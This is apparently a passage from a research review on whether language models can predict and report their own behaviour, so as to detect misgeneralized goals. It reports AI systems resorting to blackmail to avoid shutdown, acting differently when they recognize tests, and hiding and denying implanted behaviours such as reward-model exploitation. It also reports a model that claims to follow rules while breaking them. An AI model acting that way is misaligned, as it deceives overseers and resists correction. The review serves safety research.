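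Forecasts made partway through usually fell as the work went on, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Claude's average forecast of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The drop was slightly larger in attempts that succeeded, so a falling forecast did not warn of failure. In the earlier study, the Sonnet models' forecasts had risen instead. One possible reason is that those models were forecasting their own work in progress, whereas here a second agent was looking at an unfinished attempt.

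Kaddour and colleagues also told the forecaster to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This lowered GPT's forecasts by about the same amount for successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), which made it less overconfident but no better at telling the two apart. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Those larger drops for failures would make both models better at telling successes from failures, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

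This distinction matters more than the overconfidence for finding proxy goals. A developer can measure and subtract a constant error, such as forecasts that are always 40 points too high, but if the model gives successes and failures the same forecast, no correction will reveal which cases will fail. To find the few bookings where the flight assistant will go wrong, a developer needs forecasts that differ between those bookings and the rest.

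### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to forecast their own success more accurately. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated a probability, c, that the attempt would eventually succeed. When the attempt ended, the agent received a reward for each step of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

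An agent earns the most reward on average by forecasting honestly. If the true probability of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when the forecast c equals p. With a 20% chance of success, an agent that states 20% earns 0.84 on average, and one that states 50% earns 0.75. Hathidara trained four versions, each with a small extra term that affected how spread out the forecasts were.

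The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the drop came from learning that failure is common. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that gave 5.7% confidence every time would have had almost no calibration error.

The training also taught the agent something beyond this average. Over the first three steps, its ranking score rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

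To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The early ranking score for these comparisons was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. On the tasks that allowed a direct comparison, all four trained versions did slightly, but not significantly, worse than the untrained agent. The agent had learned to recognise earlier in an attempt which tasks it tends to fail, but not whether the current attempt was going wrong.

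This negative result comes from only 7 to 13 tasks per version, because the comparison requires tasks with both successes and failures. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, training did improve the score for attempts at the same task, by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole attempt.

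An agent or an outside observer can learn from a record of past results which tasks the agent fails. That knowledge may no longer be accurate after a distribution shift, such as the flight assistant's move from holiday bookings to company bookings. Hathidara tested the agent on new tasks but in the same environment it was trained in, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would be in other environments.

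### What a forecast of success leaves out

When a coding agent fails, it has usually tried to do the right thing, whereas a model with a misgeneralized goal competently does something else. If the developer asked the flight assistant how likely it was to complete a booking, it could correctly answer 98%, but that wouldn't help the developer predict which flight it would choose.

It would be better to ask the model how likely the traveller is to land by noon. Whenever the cheapest flight lands later, an accurate estimate would be low, which would expose the problem. The coding studies don't show whether a model could give that estimate, because success in them depended mainly on ability, and a model that misjudges what it can do might still be good at predicting what it would choose.

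Models can also be wrong about themselves because they never had the necessary information. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks. GPT-5's estimates were typically about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times, while two small open models tended to underestimate. On six tasks for agents, the estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. Running time depends on things like hardware and network delays, which don't appear in the prompt. A proxy goal is at least encoded in the model's weights, so poor time estimates are weak evidence that a model can't predict its own choices.

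### Answering about a situation and acting in it

Many safety tests describe a scenario in a few sentences, often with a list of possible actions, and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call these tests questionnaire-style assessments and argue that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would behave.

They give a hypothetical example of a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire, the model reads that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. An agent in that situation would instead read colleagues' messages about lunch, part of a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a switch to a new model version. Before it could decide to copy itself, it would have to work out that the email is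 about its own replacement and think of copying itself as an option.

In this example, the questionnaire identifies the relevant fact, proposes the action and makes the moral issue obvious. A real agent receives far more information, composes its own actions and reacts to their results. It also runs inside a scaffold, software that passes information to the model, carries out its commands and may give it a memory or prompt it to plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that any of these differences could change what the agent does.

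A questionnaire might still be informative if a model reacted to the description of a situation exactly as it would to the real one. This seems unlikely, because models often change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and a questionnaire differs much more than that from a working day's messages.

Alternatively, the model might recognize that the situation is only being described and predict what it would do in it. This self-prediction requires the model to have information about its own behaviour and to report it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that models have this information. The text used in a model's initial training contains no records of its behaviour, because the model doesn't exist yet, and later training does little to encourage it to learn to predict itself.

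A short description also fits many different situations. Suppose a developer asks the flight assistant whether it would choose a flight that lands by noon for a traveller who needs one. If the assistant chooses the cheapest flight, and that flight lands by noon in 30% of such cases, the correct answer is 30%. To get this right, the assistant would have to imagine a representative range of search results and predict its choice in each. If it imagined only one set, it would answer yes or no. Rare but serious behaviour is even harder to predict, because the assistant might imagine a hundred situations without including one that triggers it.

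The evidence for this argument is mixed in quality. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, and similar results by Kumar and colleagues for browser agents. These studies show that a model's behaviour in a chat is a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent, but not that models mispredict themselves, because a model that refuses a request in a chat has not predicted what it would do with tools.

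Blandfort and Pawar's weak results with descriptions are more directly relevant to self-prediction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that fine-tuned models can predict simple properties of their own replies. They think predicting an agent's behaviour is much harder, but call it an open empirical question.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for conditions under which a model's answers about itself match its behaviour. They suspected that earlier studies had failed partly because they used broad personality questionnaires, which predict specific actions only weakly even in people. They compared one of these, the Big Five inventory, with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory of people's intentions towards a particular action. For example, they asked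 the model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general, as a Big Five item might.

The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks, which measured risk-taking (the card game), conformity to a majority, honesty in reporting confidence, and implicit bias. They ran each model under 54 conditions, varying factors such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness in its replies. A positive correlation means, for example, that a model behaved more cautiously in the conditions where it said it would.

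They also varied whether the model answered the questionnaire in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to a majority | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
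| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In a single conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as comparable questions do with people. Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation was 0.40. The Big Five inventory predicted almost nothing in either setting.

The results on giving in to a majority show why putting the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation can be misleading. The correlation disappeared when they were in separate conversations. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar (0.59), but their behaviour changed completely. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that asking the model about a way of acting had led it to act that way, which made the self-report appear accurate.

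The same thing could happen with the flight assistant. If a developer asks whether it would put arrival time before price and then gives it a booking to make in the same conversation, the question may lead it to choose the flight that lands on time. The developer would record a correct prediction, but the assistant would book the cheapest flight for a customer, whose conversation would not contain the question. An investigator should ask for the prediction in one conversation and test the behaviour in another, as Binder and colleagues did.

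The honesty result is more encouraging, because most of the correlation remained when self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations. On implicit bias, models gave more stereotyped answers under the conditions where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, and they did so just as reliably in separate conversations. Someone who knew about this reversal could use the self-reports to predict behaviour, but they would have to test the behaviour first to discover it.

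The averages also hide large differences between models. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) had a clearly positive correlation across the tasks. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 in the same conversation to −0.14 in separate ones. A developer who tested Qwen only within the same conversation would have had good but misleading evidence that its self-reports could be trusted.

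The researchers then gave each model a character to play, to test whether a stable identity would make its self-reports predict its behaviour. The self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but where they had stopped predicting a model's behaviour, they still did not predict it. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that self-reports are accurate.

These findings weaken the case against questionnaires but don't refute it. They show that a self-report can predict behaviour in another conversation when the question is specific and the behaviour is stable. But all four tasks required only text answers, so the study didn't test whether self-reports also predict the behaviour of an agent with tools. The specific questions also worked because the researchers already knew which behaviour they would measure. An investigator looking for an unknown proxy goal has to choose questions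 without that knowledge.

Specific questions don't always work, either. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* turned questionnaire statements into realistic requests for advice and had people check that each request matched its statement. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in cases where people disagreed about what to do. This mismatch doesn't by itself prove that the ratings were wrong, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to 50% of recommendations. But the self-ratings also often failed to show which models gave more impulsive advice than others, a comparison that doesn't depend on the midpoint.

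### When the model recognizes a test

A model's awareness of being tested can make its behaviour differ from its prediction, even if an investigator asks a specific question in a separate conversation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that models can distinguish transcripts of evaluations from other transcripts, and that recent models show more of this awareness. They cite several studies in which it changed what models did.

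In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, agents built on models from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases, although their users had asked for nothing harmful. If models act differently when they think such a scenario is real, the measured rate depends partly on how convincing the test is. Hua and colleagues (2026) intervene on the models themselves, steering evaluation-aware models to act as though they were deployed. Such methods could measure real behaviour better, provided that the steering changes only whether the model recognises the test.

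Evaluation awareness undermines the main advantage of self-prediction, because developers would be scoring the model's answers against behaviour that appears only in tests.

Suppose the flight assistant recognizes 80% of tests, perhaps because the travellers have obviously invented names. In bookings where the cheapest flight doesn't suit the traveller, it chooses a suitable one 95% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time otherwise. Its measured rate in tests is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%, or 78%, but its rate with real customers is 10%.

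Judged by the test results, the assistant appears perfectly calibrated if it predicts that it will choose a suitable flight 78% of the time, but wrong by 68 percentage points if it correctly predicts what it will do for real customers. Developers who used those results to train its self-predictions would teach it to mispredict how it treats real customers. This could happen without any deception if the assistant had learned to pay more attention to a traveller's needs in prompts that look like exam questions.

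Asking a booking assistant to predict its own behaviour can look like a test, since customers rarely ask what it would do in a hypothetical case. The assistant may then describe how it behaves when tested. A developer could ask separately how it behaves in tests and with real customers, and investigate any difference between the answers. But checking the answer about real customers requires records of real use, and for a rare distinguishing situation those records exist only after the assistant has acted in it.

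## Self-reports from models with implanted or unintended behaviours

Researchers can only score a model's account of its proxy goal if they know what that goal is, and in the self-prediction experiments described so far, they did not. Researchers can instead use model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known behaviour in order to test detection methods. They can also study models that picked up an unintended behaviour during training, once they have measured that behaviour.

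### What a direct test would need

The test starts with training that fits two goals equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls training ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation it covers. Experimenters would train the flight assistant only on bookings where the cheapest flight also suits the traveller best, then run it on bookings where a different flight suits the traveller better, to find out which goal it had learned.

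An assistant that books an unsuitable flight might be unable to handle the new kind of booking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this in their mazes by also scoring each agent on the proxy goal, which they had never used in training. Where agents did badly on the intended goal, they did well on the proxy, so they were still competent. The experimenters would likewise have to confirm that the assistant picks the cheapest flight and not just any flight.

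Next, they would train or check the assistant's self-predictions on ordinary bookings only. Once those were accurate, they would collect its predictions for distinguishing bookings before running any of them. Each booking should offer several flights, so that the assistant can't predict its choice correctly just by ruling out the flight that suits the traveller. The predictions and the behaviour must come from the same final version of the assistant, because training a model to predict itself can change what it does.

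Two controls would help explain the result. One is cross-prediction by another model trained on the same records of ordinary bookings. The other is the generic-subject control, which here would use a question about AI booking agents.

| Predictions in distinguishing bookings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The assistant predicts the suitable flight but books the cheapest | It is describing the intended goal |
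| The assistant and the other model both predict the cheapest flight | The records or general knowledge are enough to guess the proxy goal |
| The assistant predicts the cheapest flight for itself and for booking agents in general | It knows that the fault is common, or it simulates itself and treats the result as typical |
| Only the assistant's predictions about itself are right | It has information about its own habit that the other sources lack |

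A search of research preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment with all of these parts. The search was limited and did not cover blogs or forums, so such an experiment may exist. The available evidence comes from experiments with only some of the parts.

### Stated motives in a ship-dispatching task

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. It studies whether developers can give a model the right motives by training it on documents about those motives before fine-tuning it on a task. In the main task, the model is a dispatcher who reads about five trading ships and chooses one for a route. The model can follow a charter of seven rules or pick the cheapest crew to maximize profit.

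The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with roughly 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 ambiguous examples, in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest. In tests where the required crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They also trained a second version on data in which 164 of the examples, or 2%, showed the dispatcher choosing profit over the charter. That version followed the charter only 13% of the time.

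The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation, even though one usually followed the charter and the other usually broke it. They knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to claim that they preferred following rules to making a profit. Baines and colleagues compare this with a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions to get it but seemed normal in chat tests.

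The model misreported its motives here, but it may still be able to predict its own behaviour. The chat tests asked about the charter and the model's preferences, not which crew it would send in a particular case. If the researchers had shown the second version a list of ships and asked for a prediction, it might have correctly named the cheapest crew. Its training was also not strictly ambiguous, since the 164 examples showed which goal to put first.

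The two kinds of question could give very different results here. When the researchers raised the extra cost of the charter's crew, the second version followed the charter less and less, while the first version hardly changed. A set of predictions at different prices could describe a habit that depends on price, which "I prefer following the rules" can't. The experiment already has the ambiguous training and the distinguishing cases, so adding those questions would take fairly little work.

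Another result suggests that a model can have the right rule available and still not act on it. The researchers gave a version of Gemma 4 the charter documents, then trained it on ambiguous cases by reinforcement learning, letting it reason in writing. It often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the profitable crew anyway. That model's answers to questions about the charter would reflect what it had read and would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

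### How models describe habits they learned from examples

Results are better for simpler habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models could often describe it afterwards. For instance, a model trained to take risky gambles described itself as preferring risk.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model. Even with a very small adapter on a single layer, the model that had learned to gamble described itself correctly every time. A model trained to write insecure code described itself correctly in 85% of its answers. In a game where the model had to manipulate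 someone into saying a secret word, its self-descriptions were correct 66% of the time for one word and 56% for another.

The questions were easier than predicting a choice in a new situation. The gambling model, for example, had to give a one-word answer on whether it preferred risk or safety, or rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. A correct answer shows that it has some information about its general tendency, but not that it could predict which of two unfamiliar gambles it would take.

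In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how such reports arise. They examined Gemma 3 12B after similar training and found that the adapter added nearly the same vector, a fixed pattern of internal activity, whatever the input text. Adding one such vector to the original model, without the adapter, was enough to produce accurate self-reports. The words closest to the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

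On this account, the training pushes the model towards the idea of risk whatever it is doing, so it chooses risky gambles and also answers "risk" when asked about its preferences. The self-report is accurate because the same change causes both behaviours, and the model doesn't need to observe its own choices.

This gives some reason to hope that models can report their proxy goals. If training pushed the flight assistant towards the idea of cheapness in the same way, the assistant would choose cheap flights and might also answer "price" when asked what it cares about. But this depends on how training changes the model. The assistant could instead learn a habit of choosing the lowest number in a column, which need not involve the idea of cheapness.

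Bozoukov and colleagues also tested whether different self-reports share a common mechanism. The vectors for gambling and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and removing one from the other made little difference to the reports. When they applied the gambling vectors to a model and asked about its code, only about 20% of its answers counted as self-aware, and the reverse test gave about 10%. They conclude that this kind of self-awareness is confined to particular domains.

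The experiment may only show that the two vectors concern different topics, since there is no obvious reason why a vector that represents risky gambles would make a model call its code insecure. But it also gives no sign of a general ability to self-describe that carries over from one habit to another. A developer who finds that a model correctly describes its attitude to risk has therefore learned little about whether it would report a preference for cheap flights.

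### Behaviours that depend on a trigger

Self-reports are less reliable when a behaviour appears only under a particular condition. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to play safe otherwise. The model learned this almost perfectly, even on examples it hadn't seen. But when they asked the model about the hidden condition, its answers were worse than those of the original model, which had no such condition.

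The failure may depend on the model or the details of training, because Betley and colleagues had more success with the same task. Still, it shows that a model can carry out a conditional behaviour nearly without error and be unable to report it, so researchers cannot infer accurate self-reports from a good score on the behaviour.

A distinguishing situation looks much like a trigger from the outside. The flight assistant seems normal until somebody needs to land by noon, just as the trained gambler seems cautious until the trigger appears. But the two models may differ internally. The gambler has learned two behaviours and a rule for switching between them, while the flight assistant always books the cheapest flight, and only the consequences vary with the situation. The assistant might therefore be able to report its habit as easily as a model can report a constant preference for risk,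 so the results with triggers may make proxy goals look harder to report than they are.

The comparison with the gambler who always takes risks is also flawed. Every example in that training set offered a risky option and a safe one, which made clear which trait the model was supposed to learn. The flight assistant's examples fit both "cheap" and "suitable". If training strengthened both ideas but only "cheap" controlled its choices, the assistant could honestly report that it looks for suitable flights.

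### Emergent misalignment

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the behaviour and demonstrated it. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or false answers to trivia questions, may also give dangerous advice or express hostile views on unrelated subjects. The examples don't demonstrate this broader behaviour, but they are consistent with it as well as with a narrow habit.

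In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found that models can report changes in their own harmfulness. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on false trivia or insecure code, then trained them on correct answers or secure code to realign them. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. Across 15 versions, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79.

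But the self-ratings recovered faster than the behaviour. In the trivia models, retraining cut the average harmfulness score by about two fifths, from 0.71 to 0.43, while the self-rating fell by more than three quarters, from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the models, especially the smaller ones, kept giving harmful answers after they had largely stopped describing themselves as harmful. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining had worked.

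A model's self-report also depends on the kind of harmful data it was trained on. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each model a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials, while models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time.

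In that second group, the worst of the security model's ten answers to each question was harmful for 97% of questions, and the worst of the legal model's ten was harmful for 92%. The models also tended to predict that they would not give such answers. Given one of its own harmful answers and an invented alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own as the one it would be more likely to produce only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

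These results conflict less with the work on GPT-4.1 than they first appear to. On a graded scale, the Qwen models that called themselves aligned still rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model did, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36. In both studies the self-ratings moved in the right direction, but in Qwen the shift was too small to change which of two descriptions the model chose, so an investigator who asks only a yes-or-no question could miss it.

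The successful reports might be explained by the model imitating a familiar character. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that bad medical advice makes a model act like a malicious assistant, and a malicious assistant would naturally call itself malicious. It wouldn't need access to its own internal states to do so. The flight assistant has learned to behave like a competent travel agent, who would say that they book suitable flights. The same process could therefore produce an accurate report from the medical model and the idealizing predictor's answer from the flight assistant.

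Weckauff and colleagues also tested something closer to self-prediction. Before answering each question, a model had to predict how harmful a judge would rate its answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every model overestimated the harmfulness of answers that turned out to be harmless and underestimated that of harmful ones. Models that called themselves misaligned did not differ notably in their predictions from those that called themselves aligned, so an accurate general self-description did not lead to better predictions of individual answers.

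The pattern is weak evidence of a specific bias, because any predictor that stays near the middle of the scale would make these errors. The models also often gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same question, so a model could correctly estimate that half its answers would be harmful and still be wrong about the next one. It would be fairer to ask the model for the probability of a harmful answer and compare that with how often it gives one over many attempts.

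Self-descriptions can also change from one attempt to the next, so asking a model only once can mislead. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked emergently misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave a wide variety of answers and often failed to name their own developer. In nearly every case, the models' ability to recognise their own writing also fell to about chance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking that said in one sample that its goal was to take control of the systems it was part of. In another sample, it said it had no hidden goals, then described an invented "Omega Protocol".

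### Predicting side effects before training

Developers might prefer to learn about unintended behaviours before they train a model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict the side effects of their own fine-tuning. They covered 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, and found some unwelcome side effects. For example, training models to be more cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

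Three models predicted whether training them on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another. They got the direction right 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% when predicting the same models' changes, so the models had no apparent advantage in predicting themselves. For one of the three, Qwen3.5-9B, predictions and measured changes had a correlation of only 0.23.

Running a related experiment predicted side effects much better than asking the model did. The side effects of the same fine-tuning on other models correlated at 0.71 with those the researchers were trying to predict. Instructing the model to show a trait, without any training, gave 0.58. The models were asked to predict average changes in a trait, not what they would do in a particular situation, so a model might fail at this and still predict its choice of flight. But the cross-prediction control gives no evidence that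 a model has special insight into how it will generalize.

### Introspection adapters

If a model contains information about its habits but does not report it, additional training might get the model to report it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple factual mistakes, in the hope that they would also admit to hidden objectives. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe their habits directly.

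The researchers began with one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and made hundreds of copies with different known behaviours. One copy played down fire risks, another mentioned tidal pools in unrelated conversations, and another always chose the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that could be attached to any copy, so that the copy would answer general questions about its behaviour by describing its own habit. Because the adapter and the questions were the same for every copy, the right answer had to come from differences between the copies. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

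Researchers tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties and excessive deference to users. The models had also been trained to deny these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best method and 44% with the best method that examined a model's internal activity.

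The adapter's lead over the next-best method is small, and allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient. But the adapter was not trained on any AuditBench models, and it still produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56. Much smaller adapters also worked to some extent. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models already contained the information and needed little help to express it.

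A harder case was a copy of a model organism that Anthropic researchers had built in 2025. It had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It admitted to two of these behaviours without the adapter and to 16 with it. Fifteen of the 16 had been part of its training, and it had learned the other by generalizing. It never said that it was trying to get a high score from the reward model, which was the objective behind all these behaviours.

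That one generalized behaviour is probably the most relevant success for finding proxy goals, since nobody had demonstrated it to the model, but it is only one example. The failure to report the objective fits the earlier reasons for expecting behaviour to be easier to report than goals. A simpler possible explanation is that each copy used to train the adapter had a single behaviour to report, so the adapter had little chance to learn to name a purpose that connects many behaviours.

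The adapter did worse with behaviours that the starting model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When they added the behaviour after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of the answers described it. When all the copies started from a model that already had the behaviour, only 8% and 10% did. The same models had never described these behaviours without an adapter, so the adapter still helped somewhat.

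This drop matters because many proxy goals would come from a model's main training rather than a later adjustment. The adapter learns from differences between copies, so it would not have been trained to report a preference for cheap flights that all the copies shared.

Introspection adapters also produce many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached them to models that lacked the kinds of behaviour used in training, the models often reported those behaviours. The problem was worst with the original model, where many of the reports described the copies' behaviours.

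### Adapters made for a single model

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that introspection adapters could work on one behaviour and fail on a very similar one. They tested eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. The introspection adapter always identified a model that inserted French phrases into its English replies, but never identified one that switched entirely to French when a trigger appeared. For the second model, at least 99% of the adapter's answers confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have.

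The introspection adapter's success rate depended even on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. It fell from 100% to 10% when they trained the habit of inserting French phrases with a larger adapter and different settings. An auditor who didn't know how the model had acquired its habit couldn't tell which result to expect.

They instead make a separate Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR) for each model, using its fine-tuning data. They first record the model's internal activity just before it replies to prompts from that data, and subtract its activity on ordinary prompts. The average difference is a direction that should represent what the model has learned to do. They then train an adapter that keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. On its own, this would tend to make the French-speaking model answer in French instead of saying that it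 speaks French, so they also train the adapter to keep the answers in plain English.

The researchers asked each model 100 questions, collected five answers to each, and counted a question as a success if any answer described the behaviour. SAR's success rate averaged 66% across the eight models, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. SAR gave some correct answers for all seven hidden behaviours, though the researchers counted any success rate above 10% as a signal. False reports of unusual behaviour made up 29% of SAR's answers and 59% of the introspection adapter's.

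Three models that generalized beyond their training data are the most interesting for proxy goals. One was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions, but under certain instructions it also made false statements on other subjects. Another was trained to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, and it gave other dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. The third was trained to name former German cities in response to numbers, and it began to bring up German nationalism. In each case, the training data was consistent with both a narrow behaviour and the broader one that the model learned.

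SAR often produced the broad description. For the trivia model, an AI judge classed 420 of SAR's 500 answers as correct reports of a general tendency to say false things, and none of the introspection adapter's. For the German cities, the introspection adapter produced 37 broad reports and SAR produced 13. These counts are too high, because human raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports that the judge classed as broad.

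These reports may describe how a model generalized, or they may just be vague. A direction that represents falsehood could produce the answer "I say things that are not true" whether the model lies about everything or only about trivia. Researchers could check this by making a second model that learned to lie only about trivia. If SAR gave the same broad report for both models, it would be describing the data rather than the model's generalization. Researchers could also give the data to another model and ask what a model trained on it would do, which would show how much a careful reader could guess from the data alone.

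Some evidence suggests that SAR does more than repeat the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński made adapters for five checkpoints from the training of the model that switches to French. No more than 8% of questions produced a correct report while the model had barely learned the behaviour, compared with more than half once it had mostly learned it. The report therefore depended on what the model had learned, at least for this one habit.

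SAR usually fails to identify the trigger, though, and often reports a false one. An adapter might correctly report that a model switches to French but wrongly add that it does so when greeted in Spanish. An investigator studying a proxy goal often needs to know the trigger, because a preference for cheap flights, for example, causes trouble only in certain bookings.

### How far implanted behaviours resemble proxy goals

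Most implanted behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools or poisoning recipes, would be unusual in an ordinary assistant, and the adapters learn from questions about what is unusual in a model's behaviour. But the flight assistant's habit looks like good service throughout its training. Even a model that could describe this habit in other terms could reasonably answer "no" if asked whether anything is unusual about how it books flights.

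SAR would have a related problem. The flight assistant's training data fits both goals, so the difference between this data and ordinary prompts could represent cheapness, suitability or just travel. The method might still work if the assistant's internal activity before it books a flight reflects price much more than the traveller's needs. None of the seven hidden behaviours tests this, because none was trained with examples that a desirable goal would also explain.

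Narrow fine-tuning may also make a behaviour unusually easy to detect. Hunter and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues' warning that narrowly fine-tuned models may poorly represent models with broader training. A few thousand examples of one habit can push a model in a single direction, while a proxy goal from a long and varied training run may be spread among many other changes. The weaker reports of behaviours that predate the adapters' training are consistent with this.

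Model organisms may be harder than the real problem in one respect. The AuditBench models had learned to deny what they did, and there is no particular reason to expect this of a model with an ordinary misgeneralized goal. Success on AuditBench is therefore good evidence that an adapter can overcome concealment, but weaker evidence that it can get accurate reports from a model that has never represented its habit in a form it could report.

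Emergent misalignment is a closer match to goal misgeneralization, since the model generalizes to the broad behaviour without anyone intending it. But it starts from harmful examples and leads to behaviour that is clearly unintended. A typical proxy goal comes from correct examples and is much harder to notice.

Researchers could build model organisms that come much closer to goal misgeneralization. Shenoy and colleagues already have models that always choose the cheapest home. Researchers could train a new model only on choices where the cheapest home was also the best for the buyer, and confirm that it still picks the cheapest when a slightly more expensive one would suit the buyer better. They could then attach an introspection adapter to see whether the model reports a preference for low prices or for suitable homes, and ask it to predict its choice from lists of homes it has not yet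 been tested on.

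## What self-prediction can still contribute to finding misgeneralized goals

How accurate a self-prediction needs to be depends on how developers use it. They could use a reassuring answer to certify that the flight assistant is safe in untested situations. They could investigate a worrying answer. Or they could ask about many situations and use the answers to help choose which ones to test.

### What an alarm or a clean report is worth

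In an invented example, 10% of travel-booking assistants have a misgeneralized goal. Developers describe unfamiliar bookings to each assistant and ask what it would do. They count an alarm if it predicts proxy behaviour, such as booking the cheapest flight for somebody who would then miss a meeting. Assistants with a misgeneralized goal raise the alarm 30% of the time, while sound assistants raise it by mistake 5% of the time.

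Suppose 100 of 1,000 assistants have a misgeneralized goal, and self-prediction flags 30 of them, along with 45 of the 900 that don't have one. Of the 75 flagged assistants, 30 have a misgeneralized goal, so a flag raises the probability from 10% to 40%. Of the 925 that aren't flagged, 70 have a misgeneralized goal, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability only to about 7.6%.

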